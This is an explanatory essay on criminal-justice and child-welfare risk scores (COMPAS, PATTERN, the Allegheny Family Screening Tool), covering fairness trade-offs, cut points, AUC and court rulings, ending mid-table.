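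These proposals would go further than lengthening the five-year period, because they would change the score's purpose. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported in November that statisticians were studying their likely effects. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford heads the service's organ donation and transplantation statistics. Rowe served on the working group that revised the score in 2021 and later co-wrote the study that found a smaller predicted benefit for many severely ill younger patients than for less ill older ones.

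## COMPAS and the dispute over whose errors count

A high transplant score helps the patient, but a high risk score in an American court usually counts against the defendant. A score that is too high harms a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, while one that is too low harms the victim of a later crime. The best-known of these scores is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe first developed in 1998. In 2016 journalists and the company disagreed in public about whether it was biased against Black defendants. They mostly agreed on the numbers but not on which errors to compare.

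### How the ten-point scale works

COMPAS has separate risk scales for general reoffending, violent reoffending and misconduct before trial. The developer's manual, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), gives the target of the general scale as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. Its main features are criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Race is not a feature. The developer, since renamed equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of COMPAS's 137 inputs measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score, though critics often write that COMPAS makes its predictions from all of them.

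The software weights the answers, adds them up and compares the total with those of a norm group, a reference sample of past offenders. A score of 1 puts someone in the lowest tenth of that group and a score of 10 in the highest tenth. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A high score therefore puts someone in roughly the top 30% of the norm group, whatever share of them went on to reoffend. According to the guide, a low score on the violence scale would not necessarily mean a low risk if the norm group happened to be very violent.

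Each agency chooses its norm group from eight, four for men and four for women. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report from Wisconsin's corrections department, shows how this choice affects scores. The department had been using a mixed group of 7,381 people from prisons, jails, probation and parole in six states. Compared with that group, Wisconsin's offenders in the community scored lower on every scale and its prisoners scored higher. Comparing people only with others in the same setting would therefore raise scores in the community and lower them in prison for the same answers. The report recommended switching to a Wisconsin norm group.

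COMPAS labels people by how their scores rank against a norm group, not by weighing one kind of error against the other. An agency that picks a norm group therefore also picks a relative weight for the two kinds of error, probably without knowing what that weight is.

### Broward County

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the journalists kept the 11,757 people it had assessed at that stage and matched them with court and jail records. They compared errors among the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending, but not a traffic ticket or a missed court date. They treated any medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

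| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the news story based on this analysis, concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

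Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant the same thing for both groups, because it was followed by a new arrest about equally often in each (last row of the table). Chouldechova checked this on the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) and found that the scores were approximately calibrated for both races. The shares in the last row also stayed close at higher cut points.

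Other critics attacked the method. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) summarises a rejoinder by Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, who objected that the journalists should have studied people on probation and parole, and that they had reduced a ten-point scale to a yes or no. The first objection is weak, because Broward used the score before trial. The second is fair, but the gap remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as predictions of rearrest, with false positive rates of 16% and 5%. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported a problem in how the journalists had assembled their two-year data. A growing number of fairness studies reuse those data.

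### Why both sets of numbers can be right

Four quantities are mathematically related. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members with a new arrest. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people with a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, p × N have a new arrest, and the score flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. It also flags FPR × (1 − p) × N people who have no new arrest. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one, so

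FPR × (1 − p) = (1 − FNR) × p × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

With Broward's figures, the right-hand side is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants, which matches the table. The first factor depends only on the base rate and is 1.6 times as large for Black defendants.

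A hypothetical score with two levels illustrates the mechanism. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those with a high score are rearrested, as are 20% of those with a low score. The overall rearrest rate is 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, new arrest | 450 | 300 |
| High score, no new arrest | 300 | 200 |
| Low score, new arrest | 50 | 100 |
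| Low score, no new arrest | 200 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 200/600 = 33% |
| False negative rate | 50/500 = 10% | 100/400 = 25% |

The score means the same thing in both groups, yet someone in group A who will not be arrested again is nearly twice as likely to get a high score as their counterpart in the other group. This happens because group A has more people at high risk, and 40% of people at high risk are not arrested again.

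Suppose a court tries to repair this by lowering group A's false positive rate to 33% while a high score still means a 60% chance of rearrest. The identity then requires 1 − FNR to be 0.5, so the score would miss half the people in group A who are rearrested, compared with a quarter in group B. Alternatively, the court could give high scores to 200 randomly chosen low scorers in group B. That would raise group B's false positive rate to 60%, but a high score there would then mean a 49% chance of rearrest. Moving the cut point, as the US government did with its PATTERN score for federal prisoners, changes the number of errors, but the identity still holds.

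Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different base rates, and flags are correct equally often in both but not always, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. At about the same time, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result that needs no cut point. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot give both groups the same average score among people with a new arrest and also the same average among people without one.

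Call these two averages a and b. In a calibrated score, the average over the whole group equals the base rate, so

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p.

If two groups have different values of p but the same a and b, the equation can hold for both only when a = 1 and b = 0, which means perfect prediction. In the invented example, the scores of people without a new arrest average 44% in group A and 33% in group B. The scores of people with a new arrest average 56% in group A and 50% in group B.

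These theorems leave open whether COMPAS is biased, but they show that when prediction is imperfect and base rates differ, someone has to make a value judgment about which kind of equality to give up. A judge who wants to know how seriously to take a high score needs the predictive value, while the false positive rate matters more to a defendant who will not offend again and wants to know the chance of being treated as dangerous.

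The consequences of a high score should influence the choice. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. If a flag added a year, then at Broward's error rates Black defendants with no later arrest would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants with no later arrest. If a high score brought help instead, the same error rates would mean that these Black defendants received more of it. But help can also do harm. The Michigan Department of Corrections cites a study of 13,676 offenders in Ohio in which residential programmes made low-risk people more likely to reoffend.

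Neither side examined the relative harm of the two errors either. Chouldechova mentions published estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. By the cut point rule, a ratio of 2.6 means flagging everyone with a risk above 28%, and a ratio of 15 means flagging everyone above about 6%. Among defendants with low scores in Broward, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. Anyone who accepted even the smallest ratio would therefore have to flag the average low scorer. Few people would want to detain so many defendants, partly because many of the new arrests were for minor offences.

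### Rearrest as a target

Like the target in the Utah trial, the general scale treats minor and serious offences alike. Angwin and colleagues note that driving with an expired licence counted as reoffending. They compare two people arrested for thefts of about $80. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. She had a few juvenile misdemeanours on her record and scored 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools. He had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

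Two cases can't show that a score is inaccurate, but age probably explains part of the contrast. In Broward, people under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for criminal history and other factors. In an example from the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, a 51-year-old with several arrests for assault and similar offences, the first at 33, scores 3 on the violence scale. He would score 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. Youth does predict rearrest, but many people also consider it a reason for leniency, which the score can't reflect.

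Predicting only violence avoids mixing different offences but creates other problems. Only 20% of the people whom COMPAS flagged as medium or high risk for violence had a new arrest for a violent crime. The false positive rate was still about twice as high for Black defendants (38%) as for white defendants (18%). Michigan's version has separate scales for violent and non-violent felonies, both over three years. "High risk" on a COMPAS report can therefore refer to different outcomes in different states.

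Arrests also depend on the police. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 500 out of 1,000 released defendants commit a new offence. The police arrest 400 of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 300 in the second. A score calibrated for rearrest will be higher on average in the first neighbourhood (40% against 30%), although people in both reoffend at the same rate. The records will also list 100 offenders in the first and 200 in the second as not having reoffended. No test against those records could reveal the problem, because the records themselves are wrong. The difference in base rates, which makes the fairness criteria incompatible, would come entirely from policing.

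Arrest data cannot show how much of Broward's gap between 51% and 39% has this cause. Northpointe's defence shows that COMPAS predicts rearrest about equally well for both groups. To conclude that it predicts crime equally well, one must also assume that offenders of both races are equally likely to be caught.

### Objectivity and the purposes of punishment

Green (2020) argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that risk scores move discretion to places where it is harder to see, though supporters often promise that the scores will replace biased judgment with objective measurement. One such place is the definition of risk. Releasing a defendant always makes a crime in the near future more likely than detaining them does, so a score that counts only crime makes release look bad. It leaves out the effects of detention, such as making defendants more likely to plead guilty and damaging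 their health and job prospects.

Answering the questions also involves discretion. COMPAS interviews include questions such as whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood. In 2016 a New York prisoner was denied parole after a staff member answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues, although he had committed no infractions in ten years. Green also cites a study in which staff chose their answers to produce the score they thought a person deserved. Officials also choose the thresholds for the risk categories. Depending on the tool, the highest category can correspond to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%, and officials often do not know what probability a category represents.

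Green also rejects risk scores as a means of reform, judging them by whether they help bring about a world without prisons. Many readers will not share this openly stated value judgment, but Green's criticism of the scores' objectivity does not depend on it. That criticism shows that scores involve discretion, but not that they involve more of it than judges' decisions do. A published threshold is also easier to challenge than a judge's hunch.

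Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues that even an unbiased score would change how courts think about punishment. Courts normally decide whether someone is guilty and then choose a sentence for that crime. A risk score adds a forecast of future guilt to the sentencing decision. Giving someone a longer sentence because of age or social background makes sense if punishment exists to prevent crime, but not if it exists to give people what they deserve. A court that uses the score in sentencing therefore leans towards prevention in this old moral dispute, perhaps without discussing it.

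Pruss also argues that these tools presuppose "legal formalism", the view that the law has one correct meaning that can be applied mechanically. This argument is weaker, because a judge can treat a score as one piece of evidence without believing that only one sentence is correct. Pruss accepts that much depends on how far scores influence decisions in practice. The push for mechanical sentencing also predates these tools. American federal guidelines introduced under a 1984 law set sentences with a 258-box grid.

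The strongest evidence for using risk scores is about the weaknesses of human judgment. The Michigan Department of Corrections cites a review of 56 years of research for its claim that statistical tools predict behaviour better than professional judgment. Pruss describes an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave American federal judges fictitious cases, varying how well precedent supported the defendant and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy predicted the rulings better than precedent did, although the judges' written reasons mentioned only the law. Pruss takes this as evidence against formalism, but it is also a reason to want a tool whose answer doesn't depend on whether the judge likes the defendant.

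This defence has limits, because predicting rearrest better does not necessarily make sentences fairer. COMPAS is also only moderately accurate. ProPublica found that COMPAS's risk categories ranked pairs of defendants correctly 64% of the time, but it did not test how well Broward's judges would have done alone. Judges can also override a score, and in Kentucky they were more likely to override a low score with harsher bond conditions when the defendant was Black.

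### What Wisconsin's judges must be told

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors had charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report showed a high risk on all three scales. The report to the judge included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in confinement.

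Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its formula was secret, it rested on data about groups, and it took sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that he could check the answers about his criminal record, even though the company would not reveal how it weighted them. This only partly answers the objection about secrecy, since correct inputs do not show that the weights are sensible. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, but the court accepted that including it made the predictions more accurate. Broward's figures support the court on this point. The county did not use the company's separate test for women, and 48% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men with high scores.

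The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. It also must not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes the scores has to list these limits and warn that:

- the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret;
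- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
- the developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

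The court also came close to Pruss's view of the purposes of punishment. It said sentencing serves deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, and called a tool built around reoffending and treatment a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. But the limits it set on using the score are hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community but not to decide whether to send them to prison, and in many cases these are nearly the same question. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which is difficult for any defendant to disprove.

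The warnings give judges reasons to distrust the score but little help in interpreting it. They omit the rearrest rate at which a score counts as "high", the false positive rate for people like the defendant, and the kinds of offence that count as reoffending.

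## PATTERN and the moved cut point in US federal prisons

The US government publishes the points that PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) assigns to each answer, so anyone can work out a federal prisoner's score by hand. The company behind COMPAS, by contrast, keeps its weights secret. But PATTERN's points only rank prisoners, and what happens to them depends on where officials set the cut points between four categories. In spring 2020, the Federal Bureau of Prisons was using a cut point that it had not made public.

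### How PATTERN scores a prisoner

Congress required a risk score in the First Step Act of 2018. The government released PATTERN in July 2019 and a revised version, 1.2, in January 2020. Men and women have separate scales, and each prisoner gets two scores. The general reoffending score predicts a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release, and the violence score predicts a new arrest for a suspected violent act in the same period. Critics wanted the government to count only convictions, but the government estimated that about half of the data on new convictions was missing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020).

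The table scores an invented man of 38 who is in prison for fraud and has no record of violence, escapes or breaking prison rules. The points come from the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

| Entry | General scale | Violence scale |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 to 40 | 21 | 12 |
| Short criminal record | 8 | 4 |
| More than ten programmes completed | −8 | −4 |
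| High school diploma | −4 | −2 |
| No need for drug treatment | −9 | −3 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |
| Highest score that counts as "minimum" | 8 | 6 |

The four categories are minimum, low, medium and high, and the bureau uses the higher of a prisoner's two results. This man is minimum risk on the general scale but low risk on the violence scale, so his overall category is low. He would be minimum risk overall if his violence score were one point lower. A single vocational course would take off that point, and turning 41 would take off four.

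The line between low and medium risk normally matters most because it largely determines who benefits from time credits. Prisoners earn these credits by taking part in programmes, and the credits can bring earlier release to supervision. The line between minimum and low risk had much less effect until the pandemic.

### The unpublished chart

In late March and early April 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the bureau to identify prisoners it could safely move to home confinement because of COVID-19, and to give priority to those who posed minimal risk. PATTERN was one of several factors in these decisions. According to the chart in the Justice Department's July 2019 report, a man who scored 21 or lower was in the minimum risk category for violence.

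ProPublica reported on Blayne Davis, a 38-year-old in a minimum-security camp in Louisiana who had pleaded guilty to fraud and had completed more than 30 classes. In late April he learned that his violence score was 7, and he waited for officials to call his name for home confinement, but they never did. Staff told him that he was low risk, not minimum. When he pointed to the 2019 chart, they gave him a different one, with typing errors and no letterhead, that put the limit for minimum risk at 6. It came from a 20-page draft policy that the bureau had not published.

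By 21 May the bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, or 1.8% of those under its supervision. Roughly 20% were minimum risk under the 2019 rules, though not all of them would have qualified. A federal judge accused officials at one Ohio prison of "thumbing their noses" at Barr's order and told them to consider low-risk prisoners as well.

Justin Long, a spokesman for the bureau, confirmed that it had revised the categories without informing the public. He said that the 2019 report was an interim one, with an update promised after feedback, and that the department posted this update in January 2020. He added that the draft policy "was not authorized for release".

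The January update describes a revised tool, but ProPublica found nothing in it about stricter categories. The update does explain that the department dropped two features that might carry racial bias: age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. Dropping them made the predictions about 1% less accurate, which the department and its independent review committee considered acceptable. This was also a value judgment, but readers of the update could see it and object.

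### How far the line really moved

The fall from 21 to 6 exaggerates the change, because the department had revised the features and the points between the two charts. A score of 7 in April 2020 therefore did not mean the same as a score of 7 in July 2019.

A footnote in the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) allows a fairer comparison, because it shows that the developers had set the cut points as multiples of the overall rate of new arrests for violence, which was about 15%. The cut point for "minimum" fell from 0.33 to 0.20 times that rate (from about 5% to 3%), while the cut point for "high" rose from 1.33 to 2 times the rate (from about 20% to 30%). The revision therefore narrowed both the most favourable category and the least favourable one.

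Davis had the lowest score outside the new minimum category, so his estimated risk was probably just above 3%. He would have kept the minimum label under the old limit of 5%, so he could lose it because the limit changed, even if the bureau learned nothing new about him.

The effect on prisoners as a whole was probably modest. Consultants concluded in the 2021 review that the categories had stayed about the same size, and that the developers seemed to have chosen the multiples to achieve this. If so, about as many people gained the minimum label as lost it. Counts in the earlier review imply that 16% of federal prisoners were minimum risk in November 2020, compared with ProPublica's 20% under the old rules. The releases may explain some of that gap. The stricter line can't explain most of the difference between the 20% with the minimum label and the 1.8% who went home.

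Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies such tools, told ProPublica, "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument." He also worried that officials could alter a score strategically to keep low-risk people in prison. There is little sign of that here, since the limit of 6 belongs to version 1.2, which the attorney general approved in January 2020, two months before his first memo on home confinement. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the First Step Act requires the department to publish its method, and prisoners were relying on the only chart they had.

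### Later versions

The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, printed the full table of cut points in its January 2021 review, with 6 as the limit for men. It also found that the bureau's scoring sheets had the wrong points for three entries, and that the published limit for "minimum" on the men's general scale was 10 instead of the 8 the developers had used. The bureau agreed to reassess 1,745 people. A separate check found that staff who filled in the forms by hand had put more than 20% of prisoners in a different category than a computer program did. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

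Version 1.3 followed in December 2021, with new point values and a limit of 7 for men on the violence scale. The invented man would score 6 on that scale and 9 on the general scale, where the limit was now 11, so he would be minimum risk overall. The consultants set the new limits by matching the category sizes and reoffending rates of version 1.2 as closely as they could. This carried over the old judgment about where "minimum" should end, with no new argument for it.

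The cut points changed again on 7 May 2022. A score sheet from NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, lists the new ones for women, citing an April report from the U.S. Department of Justice. On the general scale, the limit for "minimum" fell from 10 to 7 and the limit for "low" rose from 34 to 38. The scale itself did not change this time, so women who scored 8, 9 or 10 moved from minimum to low, while those who scored 35 to 38 moved from medium to low and into the range that brings time credits. The department has since published a fourth review of the tool.

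### What a stricter line implies

A stricter cut point gives more weight to the error of releasing someone who is later arrested for violence, even if every estimate of risk stays the same. Suppose 1,000 prisoners each have a 4% chance of a new arrest for violence, between the old cut point of about 5% and the new one of about 3%. If all of them are released, 40 will be arrested for violence, but keeping all of them in prison means holding 960 people who would not have been.

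The old line favours sending them home, which makes sense only if one violent arrest is less than 24 times as bad as one needless confinement, since 960/40 is 24. The new line favours keeping them, which makes sense only if the arrest is more than 24 times as bad. By the cut point rule, the ratio is 19 at the old limit and about 32 at the new one.

The pandemic was a reason to raise the limit, because prisoners could now catch a deadly disease. If that made a needless confinement twice as bad, someone who had accepted a ratio of 32 should have halved it to 16 and raised the limit from 3% to about 6%. The bureau instead applied a limit from before the pandemic to a decision it was not designed for. PATTERN also estimates the chance of arrest in the three years after release, whereas people in home confinement are still serving their sentences under supervision.

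Gerchick, Buskey and colleagues, of the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, call any choice of risk categories an implicit policy judgment about the value of freedom and the harms of imprisonment. The arithmetic supports this view, but their claim that the 2020 change meant "far fewer people" would qualify is doubtful because the size of the category seems to have changed little.

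### Why a good AUC cannot justify a cut point

The Justice Department defended PATTERN largely by citing its AUC. The men's violence scale had an AUC of 0.78 both in July 2019 and in version 1.2, although the cut point for the "minimum" risk category had moved in between. Moving the cut point could not change the AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank people.

*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes AUC a poor defence of scores that affect people's freedom. Agencies usually pick the model with the best AUC before setting the thresholds, so later disputes about the thresholds leave the choice of model unquestioned. AUC became popular in the 1990s partly because it let researchers compare models without saying how serious each error was. Somebody still has to make that judgment when the model is put into use, and a high AUC can make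 it look like part of the mathematics. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a model with an AUC of 0.84 labels six out of ten cases correctly, while one with an AUC of 0.64 labels eight correctly.

The department also cited similar AUCs across racial groups as evidence that PATTERN was neutral. But adding ten points to every Black prisoner's score would move many of them into a higher category without changing the AUC within any group, because everyone would keep the same rank within their group. Comparing the reoffending rates of people of different races with the same score is a better test. The 2021 review did this and found significant differences in 28 of 48 comparisons. Relative to white prisoners, the general scale overstated the reoffending of Black women by 6% to 7% and understated that of Native Americans by 12% to 15%.

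Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that AUC is not the problem. They agree that people misuse it, but say that any measure misleads when used alone. They object most to judging AUC against accuracy, the share of correct labels. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally and is easy to inflate when an outcome is rare. If 3% of people commit a violent offence, a model that flags nobody is 97% accurate. They also think it is useful to know how a model performs over a range of cut points, since many decisions use more than one cut point and circumstances change.

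That is a good defence of AUC as one measure among several. PATTERN's cut points have moved repeatedly, so a model that worked well at only one of them would have been a bad choice. But the reply does not justify the department's use of AUC, because Baker and colleagues accept that AUC treats all thresholds alike when some matter more than others.

### The weights inside AUC and the Brier score

A measure can treat cut points "equally" in more than one way. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, compares AUC with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. Both are built on a quantity called the Youden index. For any cut point,

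J = share flagged among people with the outcome − share flagged among people without it.

J is 0 for flagging people at random and 1 for a perfect score. Baranovski proves that AUC is one half plus an average of J that weights every share of people flagged equally, so flagging the top 10% counts as much as flagging the top 90%. For a calibrated score, the Brier score's improvement over giving everyone the average risk is also an average of J, but it weights every risk threshold equally, so a threshold of 5% counts as much as one of 90%.

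Either set of weights may not match the decision being made. In Baranovski's example, a lender with money for three loans scores ten applicants, five of whom will repay. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72, but A's top three applicants include one who will default, while all of B's top three will repay. A has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better near the bottom of the list, where the order doesn't affect who gets a loan.

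The same reasoning applies to PATTERN's minimum category. Thresholds below 5%, where both the old and new limits fell, get only 5% of the weight in the Brier score. In AUC, the cut points up to the minimum category's limit get about 14% of the weight, because version 1.2 put 14% of the men in the training data in that category for violence. By either measure, a model could do badly at separating minimum from low risk and still score well overall.

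Baranovski recommends comparing models by their J under the policy people will actually follow. This removes the irrelevant cut points but still leaves a judgment about errors, because J weights the two shares equally. Choosing the cut point with the highest J therefore treats a miss as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is how common the outcome is. At PATTERN's 15% rate of violence, the ratio is 5.7. If violence fell to 3%, the ratio would rise to 32, though each violent act would do the same harm. Baranovski notes this dependence and is working on a version with an explicit ratio.

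### How often a "high risk" flag is wrong

AUC also does not change when an outcome becomes rarer, but the meaning of a flag does. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, examines scores that courts use before trial to predict arrests for violent felonies, which follow only 2% to 5% of releases in most places. The strength of a flag is its likelihood ratio, LR, the share flagged among people who will have such an arrest divided by the share flagged among people who won't. If p is the overall rate of such arrests, the share of flags that are correct is

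1 / (1 + (1 − p) / (p × LR)).

Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for violence if released, and that a score flags 12 of them (40%) and 97 of the other 970 (10%). The likelihood ratio is 4, which Pollanen says is typical of current tools. About one in nine flags (12 of 109) is correct.

Pollanen estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS's "high risk" label for violence in Broward County and projects how often the label would be right where violence is rarer.

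| Rate of violent arrests | Correct "high risk" flags | LR needed for half the flags to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (Broward) | 47% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 18% | 19 |
| 3% | 12% | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 |

Rescaling the scores cannot help, because it leaves the order of the defendants unchanged. The true rate of violence may be higher than the recorded 3%, since judges already detain the most dangerous people, but Pollanen says that even a rate of 6% would require a ratio of about 16. Heavy policing also makes flags less reliable. In a constructed example with two equally violent groups, 64% of flags are correct in the lightly policed group and 11% in the heavily policed one, where harmless people have more of the arrests and charges that raise a score.

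Requiring flags to be right half the time is itself a value judgment, and Pollanen offers that standard only as a comparison with the legal test of "more likely than not". If one flag in nine is correct, detaining everyone flagged means holding eight people needlessly for each violent offence prevented, assuming detention prevents it. Someone who thinks such an offence is more than eight times as bad as a needless detention could accept that.

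A violent arrest follows PATTERN's flags more often because federal prisoners have a higher rate of violence and are tracked for longer. In the 2021 review's first test group, most men labeled high risk for violence had no new arrest for it within three years, but 35% did, compared with 9% of those at low risk and 1.4% of those at minimum risk.

### Michigan's pilot

Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026, at selected men's prisons. The state has about 32,000 prisoners and four main levels, which affect how freely people can move and which activities and courses they can join. It developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, and says that continually updated data will make predictions of future violence about 30% more accurate. Cartwright (2026) pointed out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict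 Prisoner Behavior* that the state did not explain in its announcement how it had calculated that figure. The state also did not say there what information the system uses or whether staff can override it.

A 30% improvement could mean very different things. If 10 out of every 100 flags are correct now, it might mean that 13 would be correct and 87 still wrong. If the current AUC is 0.60, it might mean an AUC of 0.78, or only 0.63 if the 30% applies to the gain over chance. The system might also catch 30% more of the prisoners who become violent just by flagging more people. That would put more prisoners who would not have become violent under tighter restrictions, and whether the extra safety justifies this is a value judgment that can't be made by measuring accuracy.

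Michigan says it will use the pilot to find out how well the tool works before deciding whether to extend it. The results will be hard to interpret if the tool's scores also determine where prisoners live. If a prisoner with a high score moves to a stricter level and then attacks nobody, the score may have been wrong or the move may have prevented an attack.

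## The Allegheny child welfare score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has guided child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since August 2016. It estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years of a report of maltreatment. Removals usually follow an investigation by the county's own child welfare agency, so the tool predicts how the authorities will respond to a family as well as how much danger the child is in. Michigan may have a similar problem when it tests its security scores, because the prison system will be acting on them during the test.

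### From a phone call to a label

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has about 1.2 million people. When someone calls its hotline to report abuse or severe neglect, state law requires an investigation. For other reports, which mostly concern less serious neglect, a call screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides whether to send an investigator. Staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

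To build the second version of the tool, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*) used 45,801 records of children whose cases the county had investigated after reports made between 2010 and 2014, and set aside 30% of the records for testing. Their method, LASSO regression, drops features that add little to the predictions. The 126 features it kept, out of 451, include the child's age, earlier reports about the family, and records from the county jail, juvenile probation and public mental health services, but not race.

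The software converts each child's estimated probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so a score of 20 means the top 5%, and 18 or above means the top 15%. Like COMPAS scores, these are ranks, not probabilities. Courts removed about 55% of the children who scored 20.

Staff see one result for the whole household, which depends on the highest score of any child in it.

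| Highest score | Children's ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", with no number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", with no number | Do not investigate |
| Any other case | Any | The highest score | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults. But in cases with a default, staff can't tell whether a household qualified for the label narrowly or by a wide margin.

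The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) says that the county set the original upper cut point to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse. That is a reason for a low cut point, but it doesn't explain why the county chose 18 rather than a lower score. Investigating everyone would capture even more of these children, so somebody must also have judged how many needless investigations were acceptable.

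The lower cut point has moved, as PATTERN's did. In April 2019 the low-risk label required a highest score of 10 or less and no child under 12, and it covered 4% of reports. For a household with children aged 8 and 10 and a highest score of 12, the screener would then have had full discretion over whether to investigate, but the default now is not to.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again if the county did not investigate. The developers dropped this target because a high score could simply mean that relatives in a custody dispute kept phoning about the same issue. Reporting was also the stage at which Black children were most overrepresented. These were good reasons, but the change left removal as the only target.

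The county defends this target as "reasonably independent" of the child welfare system because a judge decides on removal after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the children and the county. This is only partly convincing, because the agency influences which families come before a judge, and bias at that stage would enter the target. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The figure may differ in Allegheny, but a model trained on such decisions would learn to repeat them.

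The tool can also affect the outcome it predicts, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation can lead to the child's removal from home. The county limits this effect by hiding the score from investigators.

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their scores predict the child welfare system's response instead of harm, and checked the scores against hospital records. The table shows the odds of each kind of hospital visit after a high-risk report, relative to the odds after other reports. A figure of 1 would mean no difference.

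| Reason for the visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
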